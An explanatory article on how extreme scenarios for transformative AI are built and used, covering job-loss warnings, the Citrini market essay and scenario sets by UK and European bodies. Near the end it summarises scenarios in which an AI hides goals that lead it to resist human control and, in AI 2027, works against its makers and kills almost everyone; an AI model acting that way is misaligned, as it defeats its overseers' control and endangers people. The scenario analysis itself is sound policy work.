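# Extreme scenarios in planning for transformative AI

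## What is an extreme scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when such systems will arrive. Economists, AI companies and policy institutes therefore write scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future, without claiming that it will happen. A scenario is extreme when its assumptions or effects are near or beyond the edge of the range of published estimates. Two kinds recur in the debate about AI. In one, unemployment reaches double digits as AI takes over office work. In the other, millions of AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems.

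*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the institute of the AI developer Anthropic, presents three economic scenarios for the United States. In the most extreme, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and 11.9 percent of workers are unemployed. Banks and consultancies that published forecasts in 2023 expected closer to 8 percent of extra GDP. A scenario is therefore "extreme" because it is far from other estimates, and it can include much that people would welcome.

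### Forecast, scenario, stress test, worst case

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects, with a probability or range attached. US bank regulators publish something close to one each year. The baseline in the *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST) Baseline and Severely Adverse Scenarios* (2026) has unemployment at 4.6 percent for most of 2026, then falling to 4.2 percent. The regulators call this a scenario, but it serves as a forecast. The agency that insures US bank deposits describes the baseline as in line with a survey of private forecasters, according to RegReport's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026).

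A stress test applies a harsh scenario to a particular institution to find out whether it could withstand it. The Federal Reserve (2026) specified a global recession in which US unemployment climbs by nearly 5.5 points to 10 percent, to estimate what 32 large banks would lose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the purpose is to make sure that banks could still lend to households and businesses in a severe recession. The test assesses the banks' resilience without predicting whether the recession will happen.

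"Worst case" is the loosest of these terms, since anyone can imagine something worse. British emergency planners therefore use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office defines as the worst plausible form of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. A method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes the scenario officials should produce as "challenging yet plausible". Planners can also estimate the likelihood of such a scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population has symptoms at 5 to 25 percent.

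Here is unemployment in each form:

| Form | A sentence about US unemployment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Unemployment will probably fall to about 4.2 percent, with an 80 percent chance of a rate between 3.5 and 5.5 percent. | Over many such forecasts, the actual rate lands outside the range much more than one time in five. |
| Scenario | If AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and displaced workers struggle to change occupation, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. | The assumptions do not lead to 11.9 percent. |
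| Stress test | If unemployment rises to 10 percent in a severe recession, this bank can still lend. | The bank's losses in such a recession would be larger than the estimate. |
| Worst case | The worst plausible rate is 15 percent, so benefit offices should be able to handle that many claims. | A higher rate is plausible, or 15 percent is not. |

The 80 percent range is made up for this example. The 15 percent figure comes from a harsher run of the model by Korinek and colleagues, who do not call it a worst case. Even in their standard extreme scenario, unemployment rises almost two percentage points above the peak that the Federal Reserve uses to test banks.

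### How a scenario can be wrong

A scenario is a conditional claim that certain inputs would lead to certain effects. People can doubt that the inputs will occur, or doubt that they would lead to those effects, and public arguments often confuse these two different objections.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and the lead author of the working paper above, told TIME that he takes AI developers' technological predictions as inputs and asks what they would mean for jobs and wages. Some economists reject those predictions, and one paper set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as science fiction. The economist Noah Smith argued that even if AI outperformed people at everything, people and machines would each specialise where their relative advantage was greatest, and well-paid work would remain plentiful.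 Korinek replied that this theory, comparative advantage, shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that people would earn enough to live on. Smith conceded that governments might have to tax AI or limit its energy use to protect human earnings, so the two men disagree mainly about whether governments would do so, and neither argument depends on when AGI might arrive.

Omissions can also make a model's results wrong even when its inputs are right. The model of Korinek and colleagues leaves out the further job losses that can follow when laid-off workers spend less, a limitation they acknowledge. If that feedback is strong, 11.9 percent is too low even if every assumption about AI is correct.

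Because a scenario is conditional, events cannot refute it if its inputs never occur, and its author can always point out that it was never a prediction. Readers can reasonably demand in return that the scenario include its reasoning and use inputs that somebody can measure.

### Extreme inputs and extreme outcomes

Inputs describe what AI can do and how widely people use it. Outcomes are things like jobs, pay and output. A scenario can be much more extreme in one than in the other, as the working paper's variations show.

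In the extreme scenario, AI has reached roughly half of the tasks of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) by 2030, and nearly one worker in eight is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues then kept the technology the same but let wages adjust immediately. Unemployment was 3.1 percent, below the 3.8 percent they treat as normal, but cognitive wages were 42 percent below the level they would have reached without AI, compared with 11.5 percent below in the standard run. When they made wages very slow to adjust, unemployment rose to 15.2 percent. Someone looking only at the unemployment rate could think that AI had barely affected the flexible-wage economy.

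Total labour income can be lower with weaker AI than in the extreme scenario. The paper combines moderate assumptions about AI's reach, use and productivity gains with harsh ones about everything else: AI mostly replaces workers instead of assisting them, no new human tasks appear, displaced workers have great difficulty changing occupation, and the economy is slow to add capital. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Because labour's share of income starts at 60 percent, that is about 7 percent of what workers would otherwise have earned. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost unchanged, and there is more new wealth from which to compensate workers.

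### Deep uncertainty, and why the median misleads

Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes. Car insurers face ordinary uncertainty because they can estimate probabilities from past accidents, but there is no such record for transformative AI.

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) illustrates the disagreement about models. On one view, human brains can handle ever more complex tasks, so people whose work AI automates move on to harder work, as they have since the industrial revolution. On another, brains can only handle tasks up to some level of complexity, and machines may reach that level. Wages keep rising under the first view and eventually collapse under the second, so averaging the two produces a wage path that neither view supports.

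Probabilities are no more settled. At the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the spread, but not all of it. (Language models drafted most of that report, as it discloses, with human researchers directing and checking the text.)

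A common response is to take the median, the value with half of the probability on either side. That can go badly wrong when losses grow faster than the size of the shock. Suppose that there is a 90 percent chance that unemployment rises by 1 point and a 10 percent chance that it rises by 8, and that the damage grows with the square of the rise:

Loss at the median: 1² = 1  
Expected loss: (0.9 × 1²) + (0.1 × 8²) = 7.3

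Almost nine-tenths of the expected loss comes from the unlikely large shock, which the median does not reflect. Using the average rise of 1.7 points still understates the expected loss, because 1.7² is only 2.9. (By Jensen's inequality, when a loss curve bends upward, the expected loss is at least as large as the loss from the expected shock.) The expected loss depends heavily on the chance of the large shock, about which the experts may disagree. It is 1.6 if that chance is 1 percent and 13.6 if it is 20 percent, but the median rise is 1 point in both cases.

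Squared damage is an assumption, though some real losses also grow faster than the shock that causes them. A bank's capital absorbs small losses completely, but a loss that exceeds the capital can ruin the bank. But if the 8-point shock had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would be 1.06, hardly more than the loss at the median. An extreme scenario therefore warrants a large place in a plan only if its probability is more than tiny or its damage rises even more steeply than in this example.

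### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, did much to establish the practice of writing scenarios for decision-makers. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the US Air Force that some sequences of events could end much less badly than others. Kahn insisted that these paths were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them.

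Kahn wanted planners to look in detail at nuclear war, which they preferred to avoid thinking about. Many critics thought it immoral to write about fighting one at all. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) answered that such a war might be hideous and unlikely but was not impossible, and that leaders who had refused to think about it would make worse choices in a crisis. Kahn also warned against treating the worst as inevitable, which he thought bred defeatism, poor preparation (why prepare if it is useless?) and pressure either to strike first or to give in.

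*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, adds the practical argument that scenarios can serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce. It also responds to the objection that a scenario may be so far from reality that it misleads. It replies that nobody should use a scenario to predict, so the objection applies to bad scenarios and not to the method. This is a fair defence of the analyst who writes a scenario, but a weaker defence of the scenario's effect on an audience. The paper concedes that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do little or nothing for the rest, so the choice of which futures to write up already steers attention.

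Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, turned to scenarios because he was dissatisfied with forecasts. In *Scenarios*, his first article on the subject for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) observed that forecasts are often right, so managers trust them until the world changes. He cited five prominent forecasts from mid-1981, with a median forecast of 2.1 percent growth for the US economy in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent that year.

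In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top management one family of scenarios with a disruption of the oil supply and another with plentiful oil. The second family was meant to expose the managers' existing assumptions. One of its members, the "three-miracles" scenario, showed that business as usual was also a conditional claim, with very demanding conditions. It required huge oil finds in every region at once, although Shell's own explorers gave each region only a 30 percent chance. It also required producing countries to pump far more oil than their need for money justified, and it left no spare capacity for a war or an accident.

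The presentation impressed its audience, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that scenarios had to change managers' picture of the world, because managers choose only among the options that this picture contains. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes a passage in which he ranks discovering new strategic options as a more important purpose in the long run than protecting against risk.

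The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in Shell's 1972 scenarios. Wack, writing twelve years later about his own department's success, said that by 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain and was unsure only about its timing, its size and how governments would react. The most famous scenario exercise in business therefore had a forecast at its centre, although the Harvard Business Review (2013) has since maintained that Shell's style of planning was never really about predicting the future. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to turn them into decisions.

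### Korinek's portfolio

Korinek brought this tradition to the economics of AI in December 2023. He argued that governments should not base their economic plans on a single view of AI, just as investors who do not know which asset will do well hold several. He proposed three futures: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. He recommended that policymakers test taxes, safety nets and financial rules against each future, and revise the odds they give each one as evidence arrives.

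Unlike Kahn, Korinek attached probabilities to his futures, but very loose ones. He thought each of the three had a chance of more than 10 percent, which accounts for only 30 of the 100 percentage points and leaves open which is most likely. A planner who accepts even the 10 percent has a reason to prepare for the five-year case without having to believe it will happen. Korinek made this argument before he took up the affiliation with Anthropic's institute listed in *Transformative AI*, his lecture at the Bank of England (Korinek 2026).

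The comparison with investment holds only in part, because a country has one tax code and cannot set aside a tenth of it for a world without wages, as an investor can put a tenth of a fund into one asset. Korinek's more useful suggestions are measures that a government can start small and expand, such as a modest basic income. It would cost relatively little if AI changed little, and the system for paying it would already exist if wages collapsed.

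## Why do people use extreme AI scenarios in public debate?

Korinek wrote his three futures for officials and other economists. Most people encounter extreme scenarios in news interviews or viral essays, where the speaker or writer wants to persuade them. Some of these advocates say they choose frightening cases to get attention early, because it may be too late to prepare once the evidence arrives. Others say they want to make an abstract risk concrete, or to show that an institution such as unemployment insurance would fail in conditions its designers never considered. Critics suspect that warnings about AI's power also serve as advertising, and that companies alarm legislators in the hope of helping to write the rules.

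### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Axios interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for its column *Behind the Curtain*. It reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He attached no probability to this claim. The low end of his unemployment range equals the peak in the Federal Reserve's stress test.

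Axios also described how Amodei and others feared this would happen: AI models keep improving, the government neither regulates AI nor warns the public, most people pay little attention, and then employers replace staff almost all at once. Two of those four steps are failures to respond, so a successful warning would make the outcome less likely. In a later interview quoted in Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs*, Amodei stated the condition himself, but made a much weaker claim than 20 percent unemployment. He said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine there being no significant effect on jobs.

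In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted at length, Dario Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Will" is firmer than the "could" in his May 2025 interview, but "disrupt" is weaker, since a disrupted job may still exist. The end of the five-year window also moved from May 2030 to January 2031.

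Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, when he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. According to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he invoked the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, had noticed that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, Amodei said, if AI did 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent would expand to fill people's work and make them roughly ten times as productive. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause a big disruption anyway.

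By June Amodei was less hopeful. He argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*), and he called for government measures including wage insurance and a universal basic income. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which was 4.2 percent in June, and that he did not expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year. The early end of Amodei's original range has therefore passed without the rise he warned of, but the late end is more than three years away.

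### Warning or advertisement?

Amodei's stated reason fits his behaviour. He told Axios that most people were unaware of what was coming, that AI companies had a duty to be honest about it, and that the first step was to warn people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If governments are that slow, anyone who waits for the unemployment figures before warning them will be too late.

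The suspicion of advertising also has some basis. Amodei gave the May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting his company's technology, and Axios pointed out the irony. A claim that software could soon do the work of half the junior staff will interest employers as well as frighten staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the January essay urged AI companies to steer business customers towards new products and revenue, not just labour savings. Doing so might save jobs, but it would also sell software. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and said that critics tell people like him, "You're just hyping it up." He replied that sceptics should ask themselves what would follow if the warnings were right.

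Some of what he has said would be strange in an advertisement. He suggested a "token tax", in which the government would take perhaps 3 percent of an AI company's revenue from the use of its models and redistribute it, and he said this was not in his economic interest. His January essay lists AI companies themselves among the dangers. These statements are evidence that he is sincere, but not very strong evidence, since proposing a tax costs a company nothing until a legislature takes it up.

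Lichtenberg offered two explanations for Amodei's softer tone in May 2026. Amodei might have changed his mind on new evidence, or talk of a bloodbath might have become too politically damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Neither explanation fits well with the stronger warnings in June.

Some people suspect that large companies support regulation that hurts their competitors more than themselves, such as a licence that small firms cannot afford. A token tax would be a poor tool for this because it takes the same share of revenue from every seller. Amodei could still favour other rules out of self-interest, and his public statements cannot show whether he does. However, a selfish motive would not make the warning false.

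### How "could" became "will"

On the day the interview appeared, Fortune (2025) kept the word "could" but changed "one to five years" to "within five years", and told readers that their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct". Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism, *CEO of Anthropic Warns That AI Will Destroy Huge Proportion of Well-Paying Jobs*, also used "could" in the text, but its headline used "will" and referred to well-paying jobs instead of entry-level ones.

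The original wording made it easy for journalists to present the claim as more certain than it was. "Could" is compatible with a 5 percent chance and with a 60 percent chance, so each reader has to guess which the speaker means. Amodei himself had also switched to "will" by January. Even a rough probability would have given everyone something definite to repeat.

### The Citrini essay

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) opens with the notice that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini, a small investment research firm, posted it on the newsletter platform Substack on 22 February. Most of it is an imaginary memo dated 30 June 2028, in which the firm's analysts look back on a crash.

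In Citrini's scenario, the chain begins with layoffs in the software industry. By 2026, AI coding tools let companies build rough copies of software they used to rent, so they demand discounts or cancel their contracts. Suppliers that charge per user lose further revenue when a customer lays off 15 percent of its staff and cancels 15 percent of its licences. The suppliers then cut their own staff and spend some of the savings on AI, as do other companies with large office payrolls. In Citrini's example, a firm that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI spending has quadrupled, but its total spending has fallen by about 14 percent. Because replacing staff with AI lowers their total costs, companies in the scenario keep buying more AI even when the economy is weak.

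In one scenario, AI assistants shop on people's behalf. They compare every price and avoid card fees, so delivery apps, travel sites and card companies lose income that depended on customers' habits.

Spending then falls. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and many others like her push down pay for people already doing such work. High earners account for much of consumption (Citrini puts the top tenth's share at more than half), so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. Then companies that sell to consumers earn less, so they buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more people. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake". By the second quarter of 2027 the US economy is in recession.

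Credit losses then turn the recession into a financial crisis. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders, had financed buyouts of software firms on the assumption that subscribers would keep renewing. Subscribers stop renewing, and borrowers default, including the customer-service firm Zendesk on a $5 billion loan. The fund managers had reassured everyone that their investors could not withdraw money in a panic. But much of that money was ordinary households' savings, held by life insurers that the managers owned. Regulators now make the insurers raise capital or sell assets when they can do neither on good terms, and markets crash in November 2027.

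In Citrini's memo, unemployment is 10.2 percent by June 2028, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Lenders are starting to worry about mortgages that were sound when they made them, because borrowers now earn less. A mortgage crisis has not yet happened in the memo, but if it did, Citrini would expect a fall in shares comparable to the 57 percent drop of the 2008 financial crisis.

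Citrini's stated aim was to model a neglected possibility and leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses. The essay makes the stakes concrete by naming real companies and inventing dated news headlines about them. It also exposes some gaps in institutions. Federal revenue depends mostly on taxing people's work, and unemployment benefits are designed for people who will mostly find similar work again. In the essay's scenario, tax receipts fall just as more households need help.

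Citrini stood to benefit from the memo whatever its purpose, because a viral memo is good publicity for the firm. Fortune (2026) described its founder, James van Geelen, as the top finance writer on Substack and mentioned his claim that his portfolio had gained more than 200 percent since May 2023. There is less reason to suspect that the memo was part of a campaign for particular regulations. It includes bills to tax AI computing and share the profits from it with households, but the politicians in the memo cannot agree on them, and some warn that a tax written with the industry's help would serve the industry.

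### How much did the essay move the market?

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay "may have played a role", and noted that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The finance newsletter writer Linas wrote without qualification in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the essay had moved the Dow by 821 points. He also listed falls of 6.6 percent for DoorDash, 9 percent for the investment firm KKR and nearly 13 percent for IBM.

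The timing fits, since Monday was the first trading day after publication. DoorDash and KKR appear in the essay as victims, but IBM, which fell the most of the three, does not appear in it. Krugman pointed to other bad news: the Supreme Court had just declared most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States, and investors feared an American attack on Iran. The essay probably hurt some of the companies it named, but these figures don't show how much of the index's fall it caused.

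Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. He said thousands of Americans panicked about a Martian invasion, despite occasional reminders that the programme was a drama, because the Depression and the threat of war had already put them on edge.

Citrini's label was largely lost in retelling, much like Amodei's "could". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called the essay speculative fiction but then wrote that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan called the scenario a "forecast" and wrote, without Krugman's or Bloomberg's hedges, that it had sent a panic through the markets.

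### Objections to Citrini's chain

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply the same week. It argued that Citrini had confused how fast AI improves with how fast companies adopt it. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures cast doubt on Citrini's claim that layoffs from AI began in early 2026. But they are weak evidence about 2027, and Citrini wrote that the feedback loops had not yet started.

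The firm's point about computing costs is a stronger objection, because rising costs would slow the loop. If companies everywhere rush to replace staff with AI, they need far more chips, data centres and electricity. That raises the price of running AI, and companies keep people for any task where AI costs more. For AI to keep getting cheaper, as Citrini's story requires, supply would have to grow at least as fast as demand.

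Citadel Securities also appealed to an accounting identity. National output equals the sum of what people spend on it:

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Measured output therefore cannot rise while total spending on it collapses. This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The objection does not rule out an ordinary recession, in which output and spending fall together. Citrini describes a recession in 2027 and an economy in 2028 where "the output is still there", but does not fully reconcile the two.

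Krugman accepted that AI might wipe out some businesses quickly, as streaming did with video rental shops. But he objected that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves everyone else with more to spend, so disruption in one part of the economy need not reduce total demand. He could not think of a case in which technological disruption had caused a general crisis of this kind. The 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended.

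Krugman allowed one exception. If the people and firms that lose from AI are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this. Much of Citrini's essay is about such debts, from software buyouts and high earners' mortgages, but neither Citrini nor Krugman compares the losers' cuts with the winners' extra spending. Krugman's case is stronger because the historical record supports it, but settling the matter would require that comparison.

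The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Lichtenberg cites, partly defended Citrini. He pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of the industrial revolution when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The precedent supports Citrini's claim that workers can miss out on the gains from a new technology, but not the idea of a collapse in demand, since output kept growing.

The Rajans thought Citrini was too pessimistic about how quickly AI would replace workers. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. They also thought the scenario was in some ways not pessimistic enough, because the outcome depends on who profits. If a few AI companies dominate, they can charge high prices, and the gains go to their shareholders and small number of employees while displaced office workers compete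 for jobs as waiters and gardeners. If many companies sell similar AI, it will be cheap, and other businesses can lower their prices, expand and hire. The Rajans thought competition was more likely on current trends.

They nevertheless defended imaginative essays like Citrini's as a reason to start preparing, and showed what preparation would involve. An office that compensates people who lose their jobs to AI has to distinguish them from people whose employer was failing anyway. Paying everyone generously avoids that problem but makes it more expensive for employers to hire for the jobs that still need people. These difficulties would arise even if unemployment were far below 10 percent.

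### Extreme figures in Washington

In October 2025, within five months of Amodei's prediction, the minority staff of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, cited his number in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). They used it to support a larger claim, that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. The staff also quoted Jim Farley, the head of Ford, who had spoken in June of AI replacing half of all white-collar jobs within a decade. Amodei had limited his prediction to entry-level jobs.

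To get their figure, the staff gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a government list of 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations. They asked it whether, within ten years, machines could do each task fully, partially, with a human involved, or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in that occupation in 2023 and added up the results to get 97 million.

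The calculation's weak point is the conversion from tasks to jobs. If a machine can do 60 percent of an accountant's tasks, an employer might dismiss 60 percent of its accountants, or keep them all and take on more clients. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the machines and new kinds of work. Results such as 3,310,372 lost jobs in fast food look far more precise than a language model's guesses can be. The staff cautioned that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the figure represented one potential future in which corporations push ahead aggressively.

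Sanders went further than his staff, saying he feared the number "may be an underestimate" (*As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers*, 2025, reposted by Information for Practice). Sullivan (2025) wrote in a news article that the report estimated AI "will automate away" the jobs of 89 percent of fast-food workers, though the staff had written "could replace".

The staff's recommendations include a robot tax and a 32-hour week without loss of pay, both of which respond to automation. The merits of others, such as paid family leave and a ban on companies buying back their own shares, don't depend on whether AI replaces workers. The extreme figure mainly draws attention to these policies, which need a separate argument.

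In September 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to NPR about the most extreme scenario in the model by Korinek and colleagues (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*). "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he said, because growth on that scale would give governments options that are unimaginable today. Clark expects AI to improve very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think, so he was recommending preparation for a scenario he does not consider the most likely.

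His advice depends on tax revenue growing along with the economy. In Citrini's scenario unemployment is also in double digits, but federal revenue is 12 percent below the official projection, because the government taxes mainly wages and the gains have gone to the owners of AI. That government would have to borrow or tax AI before it could spend.

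## How is a set of AI scenarios built?

Clark's advice and Citrini's essay rest on opposite assumptions about tax revenue, which a planner who read only one of them would not notice. Institutions therefore usually build several scenarios together. How they choose the scenarios largely determines whether the extreme one looks like one possibility among several or the only possibility.

### Crossing uncertainties

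The simplest method is to take two things that nobody can predict, treat each as an axis, and write a scenario for each of the four corners. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses the pace of AI progress with the readiness of the workforce. In one corner, "Supercharged Progress", AI advances exponentially and workers are prepared for it, so many jobs disappear but new occupations grow fast. Every scenario in such a grid sits towards the end of both axes, so the set has no moderate scenario.

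Two axes leave out a lot. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British ministries test their policies, uses six axes. The office built the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team picked five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that were very important and very hard to foresee: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that did not fit together, a technique called morphological analysis. This left a shortlist of 13, from which the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

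The June 2026 edition rewrote the stories but kept most of this structure. It made labour displacement a sixth axis, separate from adoption, because a company can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis, where 1 and 5 are the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

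| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

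In Take-Off, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and from 2029 the best of them outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls these systems. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China is close behind, so both sides neglect safety. The leading system has accidentally acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control. It hides them well enough that its operators dismiss the warning signs and put it in charge of critical infrastructure. Office work disappears quickly, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The economy nevertheless grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, because owners of assets spend heavily on luxuries and investment booms.

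A less extreme AI scenario can be worse for some ministries. AI is weaker in Transformation Economy than in Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, but unemployment still reaches the level of a recession, and most of the profits go to companies abroad. British consumers cut their spending, which cancels nearly all the growth that AI would have brought, and income tax receipts fall while welfare costs rise. A finance ministry might find that harder to manage than Take-Off, where the government could tax an economic boom.

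Take-Off also combines two extremes that could occur separately. It is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability and the only one that scores 1 for security, so the set contains no future in which AI accelerates and stays under control. Its closest predecessor in the 2023 set scored 4 for safety, but the office lowered the score when it merged that scenario with another about AI escaping its makers' intentions. An official who wants to know how very fast progress alone would affect schools or pensions must first remove the rogue AI from the scenario.

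The office assigns no probabilities to its five scenarios. It also leaves out any response by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. Leaving this out is sensible for testing policies, but it will probably lead readers who take the scenarios as forecasts to expect too much harm.

Users can also change how much of the set is extreme. The Department of Health and Social Care decided that advanced AI was a safe assumption and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which raised Take-Off's share from one scenario in five to one in three. The department could then no longer use the set to test how its plans would hold up if it bought AI that then disappointed, which is a fairly common way for health services to waste money.

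### Nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings. The think tank began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were reasonably independent of one another. It turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. For automated AI research, the question is whether AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster.

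Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Centre for Future Generations staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that made no sense together, which is much quicker than checking all 512 sets. Each pair they rejected ruled out 128 combinations, because the other seven questions have 2⁷ possible sets of answers. One rejected pair was an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, since they doubted that governments would treat AI as a security priority without such automation. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which they revised with the help of 20 outside experts. For example, the staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, and the experts' comments led them to add an ending in which the rivalry continues.

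The think tank also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore reflects what the think tank wanted officials to think about, and can't be used to estimate how likely a bad ending is.

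The two projects treat unemployment differently. The think tank defined job loss as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment, and dropped it from the nine questions because it considered job loss a consequence of how independently AI can work. The British office made unemployment a separate axis. This seems better for anyone planning for workers, because unemployment depends on much more than the technology. Korinek and colleagues found that it changed when they varied only how quickly wages adjust.

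Extreme outcomes can occur without extremely capable AI, and both sets include a future in which AI progress is slow but the harm is serious. In one ending of Plateau, a company succeeds in a last, enormous attempt to train a better model. A rival publishes a similar model four months later, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use the altered model to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. Open Frontier likewise has a 1 for capability and a 2 for security.

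### One story written forward

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain through a single future, at first in steps of several months and later month by month. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models in early 2027, and during that year AI overtakes people at every task. In October, a committee of company and government officials must respond to evidence that the newest system is working against its makers. In one ending, the committee continues the race, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows development and switches to a safer design, and humans stay in control.

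Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that he wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

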